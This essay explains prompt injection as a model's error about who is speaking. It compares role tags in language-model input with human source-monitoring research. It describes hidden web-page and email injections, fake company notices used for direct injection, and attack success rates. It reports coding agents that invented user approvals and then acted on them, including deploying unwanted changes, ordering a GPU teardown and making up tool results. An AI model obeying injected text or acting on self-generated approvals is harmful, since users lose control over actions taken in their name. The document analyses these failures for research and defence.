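# Prompt injection as an error about who is speaking

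## How a language model is told who is speaking

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker puts instructions somewhere the model will read them, such as a web page or an email, and the model carries them out though the user never asked for this. One explanation is that the model misidentifies whose words it is reading. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a command hidden in a web page succeeds because it sounds like something the user would say, and the model uses that to identify the speaker. People make a similar mistake when they remember a remark accurately but credit it to the wrong person. To judge this explanation, we need to know how a model identifies who is speaking, since it sees none of the layout that a person relies on.

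### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The new token goes on the end of the sequence and the model predicts again. Each prediction depends only on the sequence and the weights fixed by training.

Suppose a person asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a web browser) to look up the town library's opening hours and add them to a calendar. The screen shows the request in one bubble, perhaps a grey line noting that the agent opened the library's website, and then a reply confirming the calendar entry. This layout makes it clear who contributed what.

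The model receives the same session as a single string. It begins with standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, which the person typically never sees. Next come the person's request, the model's reasoning about which page to open, its command to the browser, and the text of the library's page, including menus, a cookie notice, opening hours and a footer. Whatever the model writes next goes at the end. The software that assembles the string and runs the tool calls is called the harness. Fetched pages can easily make up most of the string. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), an essay by the same three authors, reproduces what an agent received after opening an Amazon page, with 90% of the page cut to keep the picture readable.

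The string is also the model's only record of the conversation. If someone deletes an earlier exchange, the model has no record of it, and if someone rewrites one of the model's replies, the model continues from the rewritten version. Ye and colleagues contrast this with people, who can tell their own thoughts from somebody else's speech without effort because their thoughts do not arrive through the ears. A model's earlier reasoning, the user's request and the library's cookie notice all arrive in the same string.

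### Roles and role tags

The harness gives the string structure by dividing it into stretches and enclosing each in a role tag, which marks the role of the text inside. Current models mostly use five roles, though the tag format varies by developer.

| Role | What it holds | In the library session | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions from whoever runs the product | The company's rules for the assistant | Follow, ahead of the user |
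| User | Messages from the person | The request for the opening hours | Follow, within the system's rules |
| Reasoning | The model's private working | The note on which page to open | Trust, and act on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's replies | The confirmation | Treat as its own output and continue |
| Tool | Results from outside | The library's web page | Use as information, never obey |

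The last column gives an order of authority. System text outranks user text, and tool text has no authority to give instructions. Researchers call this the instruction hierarchy, and developers train their models to follow it. Some add another level for developers who build products on the model. Reasoning does not fit neatly into this order because nobody gives instructions through it, but Ye and colleagues argue that in practice it carries more privilege than the user's messages. A model would gain nothing from reasoning if it re-examined each conclusion before acting on it.

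Outsiders normally cannot forge a tag, because a tag is a special token that the harness inserts into the string the model receives. If a user types the same characters into Claude, the software sanitises them, so the model may receive several ordinary tokens that spell out the tag. Text on a web page therefore cannot gain the user role by including a tag. People who run a model on their own computer control the whole string and can tag it as they like.

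The harness cannot guarantee that a role tag will have its intended effect. In a conventional program, a programmer can declare that an input is data, and the machine will not execute it. But a role tag is another token in the model's input, and the model must learn in training how to respond to it. Ye and colleagues call roles "an attempted type system for language".

Role labels grew out of a formatting trick. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, continued whatever text it received, so a person who typed in a sum might get another sum back. People learned to write "User:" before their question and "Assistant:" after it. The training data contained plenty of dialogue, so the most likely continuation after the second label was an answer. With ChatGPT in 2022, the labels became tags that software inserted and users could no longer edit. The tool role came later, at first for the results of simple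 function calls, and now carries everything agents receive from the outside world. Developers separated reasoning from the assistant role because an answer should be clean and short, while useful reasoning needs room for dead ends.

Each tag solved an engineering problem at the time it was added, and nobody designed the set as a security boundary. The tags now convey much more than authority. For instance, earlier assistant text sets the persona that later replies keep up, and the reasoning tag allows a messier style of writing. It would be a little surprising if a model trained on all this had learned a clear ranking of the tags by authority.

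### What counts as prompt injection

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, describes it as an attack against applications built on language models. The emphasis on applications is useful because the harm usually comes from what the surrounding software lets the model do. More exactly, in a prompt injection attack the model acts on text from a source with little authority as if it came from a source with more.

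The indirect form goes through a web page, a document or some other tool result. Suppose somebody edits the library's page to include a sentence, in white letters on a white background, asking that any calendar entry made from the page be titled "Pancakes". The user who asked for the opening hours cannot see the sentence, but the model receives it because the page is passed on as a string of text without colour. If the agent titles the entry "Pancakes", the injection has worked, because the agent has treated the words of whoever edited the page as a request from the user.

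*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas...* (Nolan, 2025) describes hackers hiding malicious instructions in websites, documents and emails. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nassi and colleagues in which an attacker used only an email invitation to locate the target, extract data and switch on a boiler.

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. If the company behind the library assistant has restricted it to questions about libraries, a user might send a message made to look like a notice from the company lifting the restriction. A user might also fake an earlier part of the conversation in which the assistant has already agreed. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its developer has ruled out, but many jailbreaks involve no impersonation and rely on, for example, persuasion or an elaborate fiction.

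Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether it requires impersonation. Ye and colleagues count a chat attack as prompt injection only if it imitates a role with more privilege. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, counts any attempt by a user to override higher-priority instructions. The narrower definition builds in impersonation, which makes it easier to conclude that injection works by mistaken identity. The broader one allows for attacks in which the model correctly identifies the speaker and complies anyway.

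The library page example is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that writes "Pancakes" may have mistaken the hidden sentence for the user's, or it may have recognised that the sentence came from the page and complied anyway. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened. Ye and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies, which moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same.

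### Looking inside the model

One way around the problem is to examine the model's intermediate computations. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden activation, which later layers use as input. Any information the model computes about a token from its context, including which speaker the token belongs to, must be in these numbers to affect the model's output.

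A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one such fact from the activations. For a token with activation h, the probe computes a score for each role r by multiplying each number in h by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant: s(r) = w(r) · h + b(r). It then converts the five scores into probabilities that sum to one, usually by the rule P(r) = exp(s(r)) / Σ exp(s). Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights and constants, until the probabilities match the known roles of a set of example tokens.

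The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself. A weighted sum can succeed only if the information is already in a fairly accessible form inside the model. A successful probe proves only that the information is present, so showing that the model uses it takes a separate experiment.

A probe trained on ordinary chat data might also learn to detect questions instead of the user role, because the text inside user tags mostly looks like questions and requests. Ye and colleagues built their role probes to avoid this, and report that the probes tend to classify text imitating a role as that role, whatever its tag.

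### How exposed current models are

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate means little unless readers also know how many tries the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from the failures.

Prompt injection can become much more likely to succeed when an attacker tries repeatedly. VentureBeat reported that against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt on the screen tasks had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would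 have been about 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200, so some targets must have been far harder than others.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, reached success rates near 100% against leading models of the time, even though those models had near-perfect scores on the standard injection benchmarks. Ye and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a benchmark replays a fixed list of attacks, while a person rewords an attack until it gets through. Following Wang and colleagues, they separate two ways of resisting. A model can ignore the pancake sentence because it identifies the sentence as part of a web page, which should work however the attacker phrases it. It can also recognise a kind of request that appeared in its training, but this helps much less against a new kind. In December 2025, Nolan reported OpenAI's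 statement that attacks of this kind on AI browsers were probably permanent.

Attack success rates have fallen a long way since. Ye and colleagues cite a test from May 2026 in which automated attacks still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. It has also retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. The attacks in the new tests come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming programme, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model. The scores are therefore strong evidence that the model resists attacks like GPT-Red's, but weaker evidence that it resists other kinds.

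Anthropic (2026), in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. The chance that an attack would succeed at least once in 15 attempts was 1.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.1% for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 83.2% for Haiku 5.5's predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining failures were in tasks where it operated a computer through its screen. The rate was 24.4% in those tasks and 0.2% in coding. In a separate test, Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models, and fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Haiku 5.5. Neither test included the extra protections that Anthropic builds into its products.

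Gray Swan is an outside tester, but some of its researchers co-wrote *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two government institutes. The paper reports on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection attacks.

Anthropic ran Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive tool, against Claude Fable 5.1 in 14 screen-based scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07%, compared with 2.50% for Claude Fable 5. But the two successes were in different scenarios, so an attacker with 200 tries got through in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. The 0.07% rate is the better guide to the risk from a single malicious email. The 14% rate is probably closer for a page that thousands of agents visit, when the attacker can see what works and revise the text.

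## How people work out who said something

People are often good at remembering what somebody said and much worse at remembering who said it. In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) asked 102 people to play a police interviewer and watch five recorded witnesses describe the same invented assault in a nightclub. Each witness gave four details that none of the others gave, such as the name of the club. A few minutes later, the participants who had only watched got 83% of multiple-choice questions about these details right, but they matched the details to the correct witness only 43% of the time, even when looking at photographs of all five. Random guessing would give 20%, so if people either knew the witness or guessed evenly among the five, they knew for about 29% of the details. For roughly a fifth of their wrong matches, they reported remembering which witness gave the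 detail.

### Memories without labels

Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from source monitoring. The review *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account, the source monitoring framework. Its central claim is that memories usually carry no label of origin. When people recall a remark, they also recall some features of the occasion, such as the sound of a voice or the effort of working something out, and they infer the source from these. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to the radio.

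The inference works because different kinds of experience tend to leave different traces. Memories of things people saw or heard usually contain more perceptual detail and more information about time and place, while memories of things they imagined usually contain more traces of the mental work of imagining. But Johnson and Mitchell point out in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so a person who weighs the evidence sensibly will still sometimes be wrong. On this view, the same process produces both errors and correct answers, and someone whose memory is working normally can still tell a friend a joke that the friend told them last week.

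Most source judgements are quick. For example, a person may decide that an event probably happened because the memory seems vivid. Johnson and Mitchell call these judgements heuristic and contrast them with slower, systematic ones, in which the person retrieves more information or reasons about whether the memory is plausible. Someone may clearly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, for instance, and then recall that Frank was out of town that weekend. People check more when a mistake would have serious consequences, and less when they are short of time or distracted.

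Either way, the person needs a criterion, a standard for how much evidence is enough. Someone leaving for work may accept a faint image of turning the key as proof of having locked the door. The same person leaving for a fortnight abroad will probably want a more distinct memory, or go back and check. With a stricter criterion, people accept fewer false memories but also fewer true ones, so a drop in false memories doesn't by itself show that someone has become better at telling sources apart.

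The framework has so many adjustable parts that it can explain almost any single error after the fact. It is easier to test when an experimenter changes one part, such as how alike the sources are, and predicts which errors will increase. The University of Bristol's *The suggestibility effect* describes a rival, fuzzy-trace theory, in which people remember the origin of an experience as a separate aspect of it, and that memory fades with time. Both accounts predict more source errors after a delay, so an experiment that only adds a delay cannot distinguish them.

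### Other people's words and one's own

Suppose someone planning a lunch with colleagues remembers a suggestion to try the Turkish restaurant. Psychologists call it external source monitoring when the person tries to work out whether Ana or Ben suggested it, because both candidates are other people. Working out whether the idea was Ana's or the person's own is reality monitoring, which separates what came from outside from what the person produced. Working out whether the person made the suggestion or only thought of making it is internal source monitoring.

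The useful cues differ between these judgements. People's memory of working out an idea is good evidence that it was their own, but it cannot help them choose between Ana and Ben. It is also little help in deciding whether they said the idea aloud, because they had the idea either way. Evidence for that has to come from the speaking itself, such as the sound of their own voice.

In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories* (1980), Raye and Johnson had pairs of students take turns producing words while other students listened. Later, everyone had to say who had produced each word. The speakers, who only needed to tell their own words from their partner's, did better than the listeners, who had to tell two other people apart. Foley, Johnson and Raye (1983) found that six-year-olds could separate their own words from another person's about as well as older children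 could, but were worse at separating what they had said from what they had only thought. Differences like these are easy to miss when source memory is measured with a single score.

Mistakes in reality monitoring tend to favour outside sources. In 1981, the year they set out their account of reality monitoring, Johnson and Raye reported with two colleagues that people who falsely recognised a word nobody had produced tended to credit it to the other person rather than to themselves. They called this the "it had to be you" effect. People expect to remember coming up with a word, so if one feels familiar but they don't remember thinking of it, they conclude that it must have been someone else's. This rule is reasonable because people generally do remember their own words better, but it leads them to attribute weak memories to outside sources.

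Garrison, Johnson and colleagues tested this with 45 young adults and 288 familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants received either the whole pair or only the first word, in which case they had to supply the second. They read the words on a screen or heard them through headphones, and said the completed pair either aloud or silently. In the test, they received the first word again and had to decide whether they had been given its partner, had supplied it themselves, or had not encountered the pair earlier in the experiment.

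After a correction for false alarms, people recognised 90% of the pairs they had completed and 83% of those they had been given whole. They judged sources more accurately if they had said their words aloud than if they had only thought them. Their own words were much harder to identify when they had heard the pairs through headphones than when they had read them, presumably because inner speech is more like a heard voice than like print. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

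People were also biased towards calling their own words external. Claiming to have been given a word made up a larger share of their errors on words they had supplied than the opposite mistake did of their errors on words they had been given. This measure probably exaggerates the bias, because it divides misattributions by all errors, including failures to recognise a pair at all, and people forgot fewer of their own words. If they had misattributed 6 words in every hundred in both directions, but forgotten 10 of their own and 17 of the others, the scores would have been 38% and 26% without any bias. Still, Garrison and colleagues cite many earlier studies that found the same bias, some of them with other measures, so it is unlikely to be only an artefact.

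The same bias appears when neither source is oneself. In *Monitoring false recognition with criterial recollection* (2004), people studied items as red words, as pictures or as both, then took memory tests that showed only black words. Their source errors followed an "it had to be a word" pattern. They expected pictures to leave detailed memories, so when the detail was missing they tended to decide they had seen a word. In both cases people attribute a weak memory to whichever source they expect to leave weaker memories.

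### Sources that resemble each other

People confuse sources more often when the sources are more alike. Johnson, Foley and Leach showed this in a 1988 study in which participants heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. The participants later claimed to have heard more of the imagined words if they had imagined them in the speaker's voice instead of their own. Imagining the speaker's voice gave those words a quality that people normally treat as evidence that they heard something.

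The evidence people use to judge where a memory came from can come from a different event. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin report three studies in which people saw some objects and imagined others. People more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it looked like an object they had seen or was related to it in meaning. Errors increased with the number of real objects that the imagined one resembled. For example, someone who had seen a magnifying glass and imagined a lollipop might use the remembered shape of the magnifying glass as evidence of having seen the lollipop.

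The five witnesses in the nightclub experiment were all women of similar age telling nearly the same story, which probably explains much of why participants confused them. The 43% source accuracy should therefore not be treated as normal for a conversation among people who differ more. Hanway and colleagues also tested the effect of distraction by having half the participants think up and write down follow-up questions while they watched. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* cites earlier evidence that poor attention harms memory for the source more than memory for the item. Here the extra task reduced memory for the details from 83% to 77%, but source accuracy fell only from 43% to 40%, a difference well within chance. Perhaps the undistracted participants had already learned so little about who said what that distraction could not reduce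 it much further.

When people misremember who said something, they also tend to credit someone who resembles the real speaker. Taylor, Fiske, Etcoff and Ruderman studied this in 1978 with what became known as the "who said what" task. Participants followed a recorded discussion among six men, three black and three white, and then matched each suggestion to a speaker. When they chose the wrong man, they disproportionately chose one of the same race as the real speaker. The researchers found a similar pattern with men and women.

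The raw counts need a correction because, for each statement, two of the possible wrong answers are people of the speaker's race and three are people of the other race. Random errors would therefore be same-race errors 40% of the time, so researchers multiply the number of cross-race errors by two-thirds before comparing. Same-race errors were still more common after this correction. People apparently remembered the speaker's race even when they had forgotten which individual spoke.

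### Suggestions that people remember seeing

Eyewitnesses who later read or hear about an event have to keep that account separate from what they saw. In 1978 Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign. Some then answered a question that mentioned the wrong sign, and a week later these people were worse at picking out the slide they had seen. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

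Loftus at first argued that the new information overwrote the old. McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985 that a misled witness might choose the wrong sign without any change to the memory. A witness who never noticed the sign, for instance, might rely on what the question implied. They tested this by showing people a hammer, mentioning a screwdriver afterwards, and offering a choice between the hammer and a wrench. The suggestion no longer had any effect, which is hard to explain if it had erased the memory of the hammer. In *And That's the Way It Was?*, a thesis that reviews the dispute, Nuest (1993) notes that Chandler later found an effect with the same kind of test, using sections of a lily pond that were hard to tell apart. So misleading information may impair the original memory in some cases but not in others.

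Lindsay and Johnson suggested in 1989 that a witness might remember both an event and a later suggestion about it, but lose track of which was which. They showed people a photograph of four people in a cluttered office. Everyone then read a description of the photograph, and half of them read a version that mentioned eight objects that were not in it. Some participants took a yes/no test on whether each object had been in the photograph. The others said whether each object had been in the photograph, the text, both or neither.

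On the yes/no test, misled people claimed to have seen objects that only the text had mentioned. The misinformation effect disappeared when people were asked about source. A second experiment fixed two possible flaws in the first. The yes/no group now had to say whether they remembered seeing each object, and the source group's instructions no longer hinted that some objects had appeared only in the text. The result was the same. Both groups had studied the same material, so the question must have changed how they used their memories. People can answer a yes/no question from familiarity, but a question about source leads them to look for features that would distinguish the picture from the text.

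Nuest repeated the experiment with a week between the photograph and the text. Of 186 students, the analysis included the 99 whose scores on a questionnaire about mental imagery were clearly above or below average. The table gives the mean number of suggested objects, out of eight, that each group attributed to the photograph. Students who read the accurate text had not seen or read about these objects, so their means show how often people make the mistake without any suggestion.

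| Test and imagery | Misleading text | Accurate text |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, strong imagery | 3.33 | 1.91 |
| Yes/no, weak imagery | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Source, strong imagery | 1.71 | 0.83 |
| Source, weak imagery | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Nuest concluded that asking about source had again prevented the misinformation effect, but the figures support a weaker claim. Averaged over the two imagery groups, the misleading text added about 0.8 of an object on the yes/no test and 0.4 on the source test, a difference that was not statistically significant. The source question also reduced correct answers. People credited the photograph with 2.2 of the eight objects that had appeared only there, compared with 3.5 on the yes/no test. Lindsay and Johnson had found a similar overall reduction, which they attributed to people applying a stricter criterion when asked about source.

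The scoring is also a problem. As the thesis describes it, the source test counted answers of "picture" but not "both", though someone who answers "both" also claims to have seen the object. This would make the source group look more cautious than it was. And because the text came just before the test, participants had a fresh memory of reading the suggested objects, unlike a witness who reads a newspaper report months before a trial.

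None of this shows that people ever genuinely come to remember seeing something that was only suggested to them. Zaragoza, who had argued against overwriting, investigated this with Lane in five experiments published in 1994. They asked people specifically whether they remembered seeing the suggested items in the original event, and some did. The errors were more common when the suggestion came in a question about the event than in a narrative, perhaps because answering the question made people picture the scene again and add the suggested item to it. But the size of the effect varied considerably, and Zaragoza and Lane concluded that suggestion does not inevitably cause such errors.

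### Familiarity with no source attached

People sometimes misjudge a source because they remember nothing about it and have only a sense of familiarity. Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko showed this in 1989 using made-up names such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Participants read a list of names and learned that none of them was famous. They then judged the fame of a longer list that mixed these names with new ones and some moderately famous people. Participants tested immediately were less likely to call the old non-famous names famous than the new non-famous names, because remembering a name from the list ruled it out. Those tested a day later were more likely to call the old names famous. The names still felt familiar, but participants no longer connected that feeling with the list and took it as a sign of fame.

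The reversal makes this stronger evidence than a simple rise in errors would be. Anyone who remembered where they had seen the name Sebastian Weisdorf would have known he was not famous, so those who got it wrong must have found the name familiar without remembering its source. They drew a wrong conclusion from that familiarity, but they made no explicit mistake about the source, because nobody asked them where a name came from.

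In unconscious plagiarism, people take someone else's idea for their own. Brown and Murphy reported the first laboratory study of this in 1989. Groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Afterwards, each person tried to recall their own answers and then to produce new ones that nobody had given. The instructions forbade repetition, but roughly 3% to 9% of responses, depending on the task, repeated another person's. People most often repeated the person who had spoken just before them, probably because they had been busy preparing their own turn.

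This can mostly be reconciled with the tendency to credit weak memories to others by separating two tasks, coming up with new answers and recalling one's own earlier ones. A person who offers someone else's answer as new has not noticed that it is a memory, so the "it had to be you" rule doesn't apply. The rule should apply when people recall their own answers, because they know they are remembering. In that task, the framework predicts plagiarism mainly for ideas on which a person has done some mental work. Stark, Perfect and Newstead found this in 2005. People who had spent time improving other people's ideas later claimed more of those ideas as their own, while people who had only imagined the ideas vividly did not.

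Marsh, Landau and Hicks found in 1997 that people plagiarised less in a brainstorming task when the procedure made them consider where their ideas had come from. Many of the errors therefore came from people who had the relevant information but did not use it.

### Guessing from what one expects

When people cannot remember where a statement came from, they often choose the most plausible source. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This strategy works when sources behave as expected, but it fails when a left-wing paper prints something conservative. People who rely on it may not realise that they have inferred the source instead of remembering it.

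Expectations shape memory for scenes in a similar way. Johnson and Mitchell describe a study by Brewer and Treyens in which people waited briefly in an office. Many later remembered seeing books, though the office had none, and forgot a skull that was there. But this does not show whether expectation changed what they remembered or only how they filled the gaps.

In 2000, Bayen and colleagues tested whether expectations affect people's memory for who said something or their guesses about it. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each make some remarks, and people later have to say who made which. They will correctly attribute more of the doctor's medical remarks than of the lawyer's. Someone who had forgotten every speaker and always guessed the doctor for medical remarks would show the same advantage, so it doesn't prove that people remember expected combinations better. Bayen and colleagues therefore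 used a statistical model that estimates memory for the source separately from guessing. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reports that they found expectation affected the guesses but not the ability to remember the source. If the lawyer made most of the medical remarks, people's later guesses tend to reflect that experience.

The same distinction applies to the "who said what" task. Someone who picks a man of the right race may remember the speaker's race, or may have guessed it from the content of the remark. Klauer and Wegener built a model in 1998 to separate the two, because raw error counts don't distinguish them. *Does sleep benefit source memory?* points out that the scores researchers in the field commonly use mix memory for the item, memory for the source and guessing. The 43% from the nightclub experiment is one such score, although a correction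 for evenly distributed guessing deals with part of the problem.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that expectation affects only guessing. First, other work suggests that strong prior associations may influence how people initially connect an item with its context, especially when their attention is limited. Second, models of the kind Bayen and colleagues used generally assume that people either know the source or guess, whereas in the framework a faint impression of a deep voice is partial evidence. Such models might well count some weak remembering as guessing.

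Expectation can also change how much evidence people demand. In 1995, Banaji and Greenwald repeated the fame experiment with men's and women's names and found that familiarity made men's names seem famous more readily than women's. Their analysis attributed the difference to the criterion, meaning that participants needed less evidence to call a man famous than a woman. Participants were not noticeably better at telling famous names from unknown ones when the names were men's.

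### Messages that outlast their source

People may discount a statement because they distrust its source, and then come to believe it later. In 1951 Hovland and Weiss gave students articles on current controversies and attributed each to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. Some students were told that an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trusted sources changed far more minds. Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, so little of the difference remained. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement the sleeper effect.

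Many students could still name the source of an article when asked, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that people stop connecting a message with its source unless something prompts them. Kelman and Hovland found support for this in 1953. When they reminded some listeners of the speaker three weeks after a talk, trusted speakers were again more persuasive than distrusted ones. So the sleeper effect need not involve misattribution, because a person can know that a claim came from *Pravda* and fail to use that knowledge when deciding whether to believe it.

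The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald failed to find it in a series of experiments and asked in 1974 whether it was time to abandon it. The trouble was partly that a looser definition counted any narrowing of the gap between agreement with a trusted source and agreement with a distrusted one. That gap can close because agreement with the trusted source falls faster, without anyone becoming more persuaded by the distrusted source. The stricter definition requires agreement with the distrusted source to rise.

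In 1988 Pratkanis, Greenwald and two colleagues reported 17 experiments showing when such a rise happens. It occurred reliably when people noted the important arguments as they read, learned only afterwards that the message was unreliable, and then rated how much they trusted the communicator. When the warning came first, the effect generally did not appear. The researchers concluded that the message and the warning make separate impressions, and that the warning's fades faster. A reader who knows from the start that the source is unreliable can discount each argument while reading it, so the message makes less of an impression that could resurface later.

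Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 meta-analysis largely supported this. Persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the warning had made a strong initial impression. The increase was larger when the warning came after the message, and among people who were more able or more motivated to think about what they read. Careful readers are therefore still susceptible to the effect, because the attention they give to the arguments helps the arguments last longer than the warning.

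## Whether models can tell their own words from other people's

People sometimes credit their own ideas to somebody else, and coding agents make what looks like the same mistake with no attacker involved. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. Claude found five real typos. It then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied that the message had come from Dwyer.

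A second case did less harm. Claude had partly finished a search for cheap flights and asked whether to search again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question in the user's voice, saying that this was enough, making small talk about a captcha and stating a plan to check the Paris route by hand.

By April, other people had run into the same problem. Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), mentions a Reddit user whose agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an order to shut down an expensive AI chip, and then claimed the user had given the order. Another agent asked whether it should commit its progress, meaning save its changes to the project's history, and treated its own question as permission.

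In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Young describes agents that checked on training runs at intervals. Between checks, the agents sometimes wrote a message labelled as coming from the human and then obeyed it, for instance by changing how they monitored the run. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

These anecdotes don't show how often the error occurs. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. Even if the error is rare, it is serious, because agents tend to ask for approval just before the steps that are hardest to undo.

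### The harness or the model

Two things go wrong in each of these cases. First, the model writes a line that the user might have written. A model trained on dialogue can continue either side of a conversation. It normally ends its turn by producing a special token, and the harness then stops it and waits for the user. If the model keeps going, the user's reply is a likely continuation. Second, the line is mistaken for the user's, which could be the fault of either the harness or the model.

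Dwyer at first blamed the harness, which might be putting the model's reasoning under the user's tag. If so, Claude was reading its input correctly when it replied that Dwyer had sent the message. Ye and colleagues instead hold that the tag is right and the model judges who is speaking by how the line sounds. They cite the Claude reports as role confusion without an attacker.

The tags in the string would settle the matter, but users normally see only what the harness displays. In March, a commenter on Young's post had a session in which the line "Yes, please commit" appeared after a background task finished. Claude Code marked the line with the symbol it uses for the model's output and marked the user's real messages with a different one, so the harness had apparently recorded the line as the model's. When the user objected, Claude answered that the message had seemed to come from the user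 and that it would disregard it. That answer is weaker evidence than the display, since a model may agree with whatever the user just said.

Young's cases also suggest that the error comes from the model, because the messages start with a label in ordinary words. A model imitating a written transcript would produce such a label, whereas a harness that mixed up the roles would use the wrong tag.

In an update to the April article, Dwyer adds that people had reported similar errors with other interfaces and other models, including on ChatGPT's website, which a bug in Claude Code cannot explain. The errors also seem to cluster in conversations close to the maximum length a model can take in. This could be because the model loses track of the tags in a long string. The harness is almost as good an explanation, because harnesses often shorten long conversations by summarising them, and a summary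 can blur who said what.

In one confirmed case, the harness was partly at fault. On the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, a reply in the thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* traces similar behaviour to two bugs. Cursor's software sometimes told the model that its last response had been interrupted when it was complete, so the model carried on. The model also copied the markers for the user's turn into its output. The software did not neutralise these markers, so the text looked like a real message from the user.

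Anthropic does not appear to have explained the invented messages publicly. In April 2026 it published a postmortem on complaints about Claude Code's quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarises the postmortem as finding three faults in the harness and none in the models. One fault, introduced on 26 March, kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. This fault removed text without relabelling any and began two months after Dwyer's first report, so it cannot be the original cause. It might have made the problem worse, since the reasoning behind a decision is good evidence of who made it.

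Models also invent text for roles other than the user's. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) cites an open bug report in which the model made up both a tool's output and a user instruction when part of a batch of tool calls had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing. The model apparently filled the gap with text it predicted would be there.

Misperception by the model explains more of these cases than mislabelling by the harness, although the Cursor thread shows that the two can combine. But an agent that acts on an approval it invented may not have attributed that approval to the user. In most transcripts an approval is followed by the approved action, so a model that has just written an approval is likely to write the action next. Claude's claim that Dwyer had sent the message is clearer evidence of misattribution, but Claude made it only afterwards,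 in answer to a question.

### A user's idea in the model's voice

Models also seem to make the opposite error and present someone else's idea as their own. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to each task they took from six existing benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, a language model that could see the correct answer wrote the suggestions. All five models they tested did worse on almost every benchmark. The largest drop was on a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

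In logs from software repair tasks, the researchers noticed that agents sometimes presented the user's wrong suggestion as their own. In one task, the user suggested that a bug in the web framework Django came from login forms that failed to clean up usernames. The agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem." In another, an agent called the user's theory its own "gut feeling".

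To measure this, Wu and colleagues had a language model extract every statement in which an agent indicated whose idea something was. The model then sorted these statements into first person ("I think") and third person ("the user suggested"), and judged which were about the wrong suggestion. They did the same for tasks without a suggestion, because an agent can come up with the same wrong idea unaided. In both models they compared, first-person claims to the idea more than doubled when the user had suggested it.

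It is less clear that the agents had lost track of the source. Anyone who accepts a suggestion can honestly say "I think the fault is in the login forms" without claiming to have thought of it first. The suggestions also began with "I think", so an agent that repeated one closely would repeat the first person too. Phrases such as "my initial thought" are better evidence, because an agent that uses them is wrong about where the idea began. Even these could be a habit of style. A more direct test would be to ask the agent at the end of the task who had proposed the idea.

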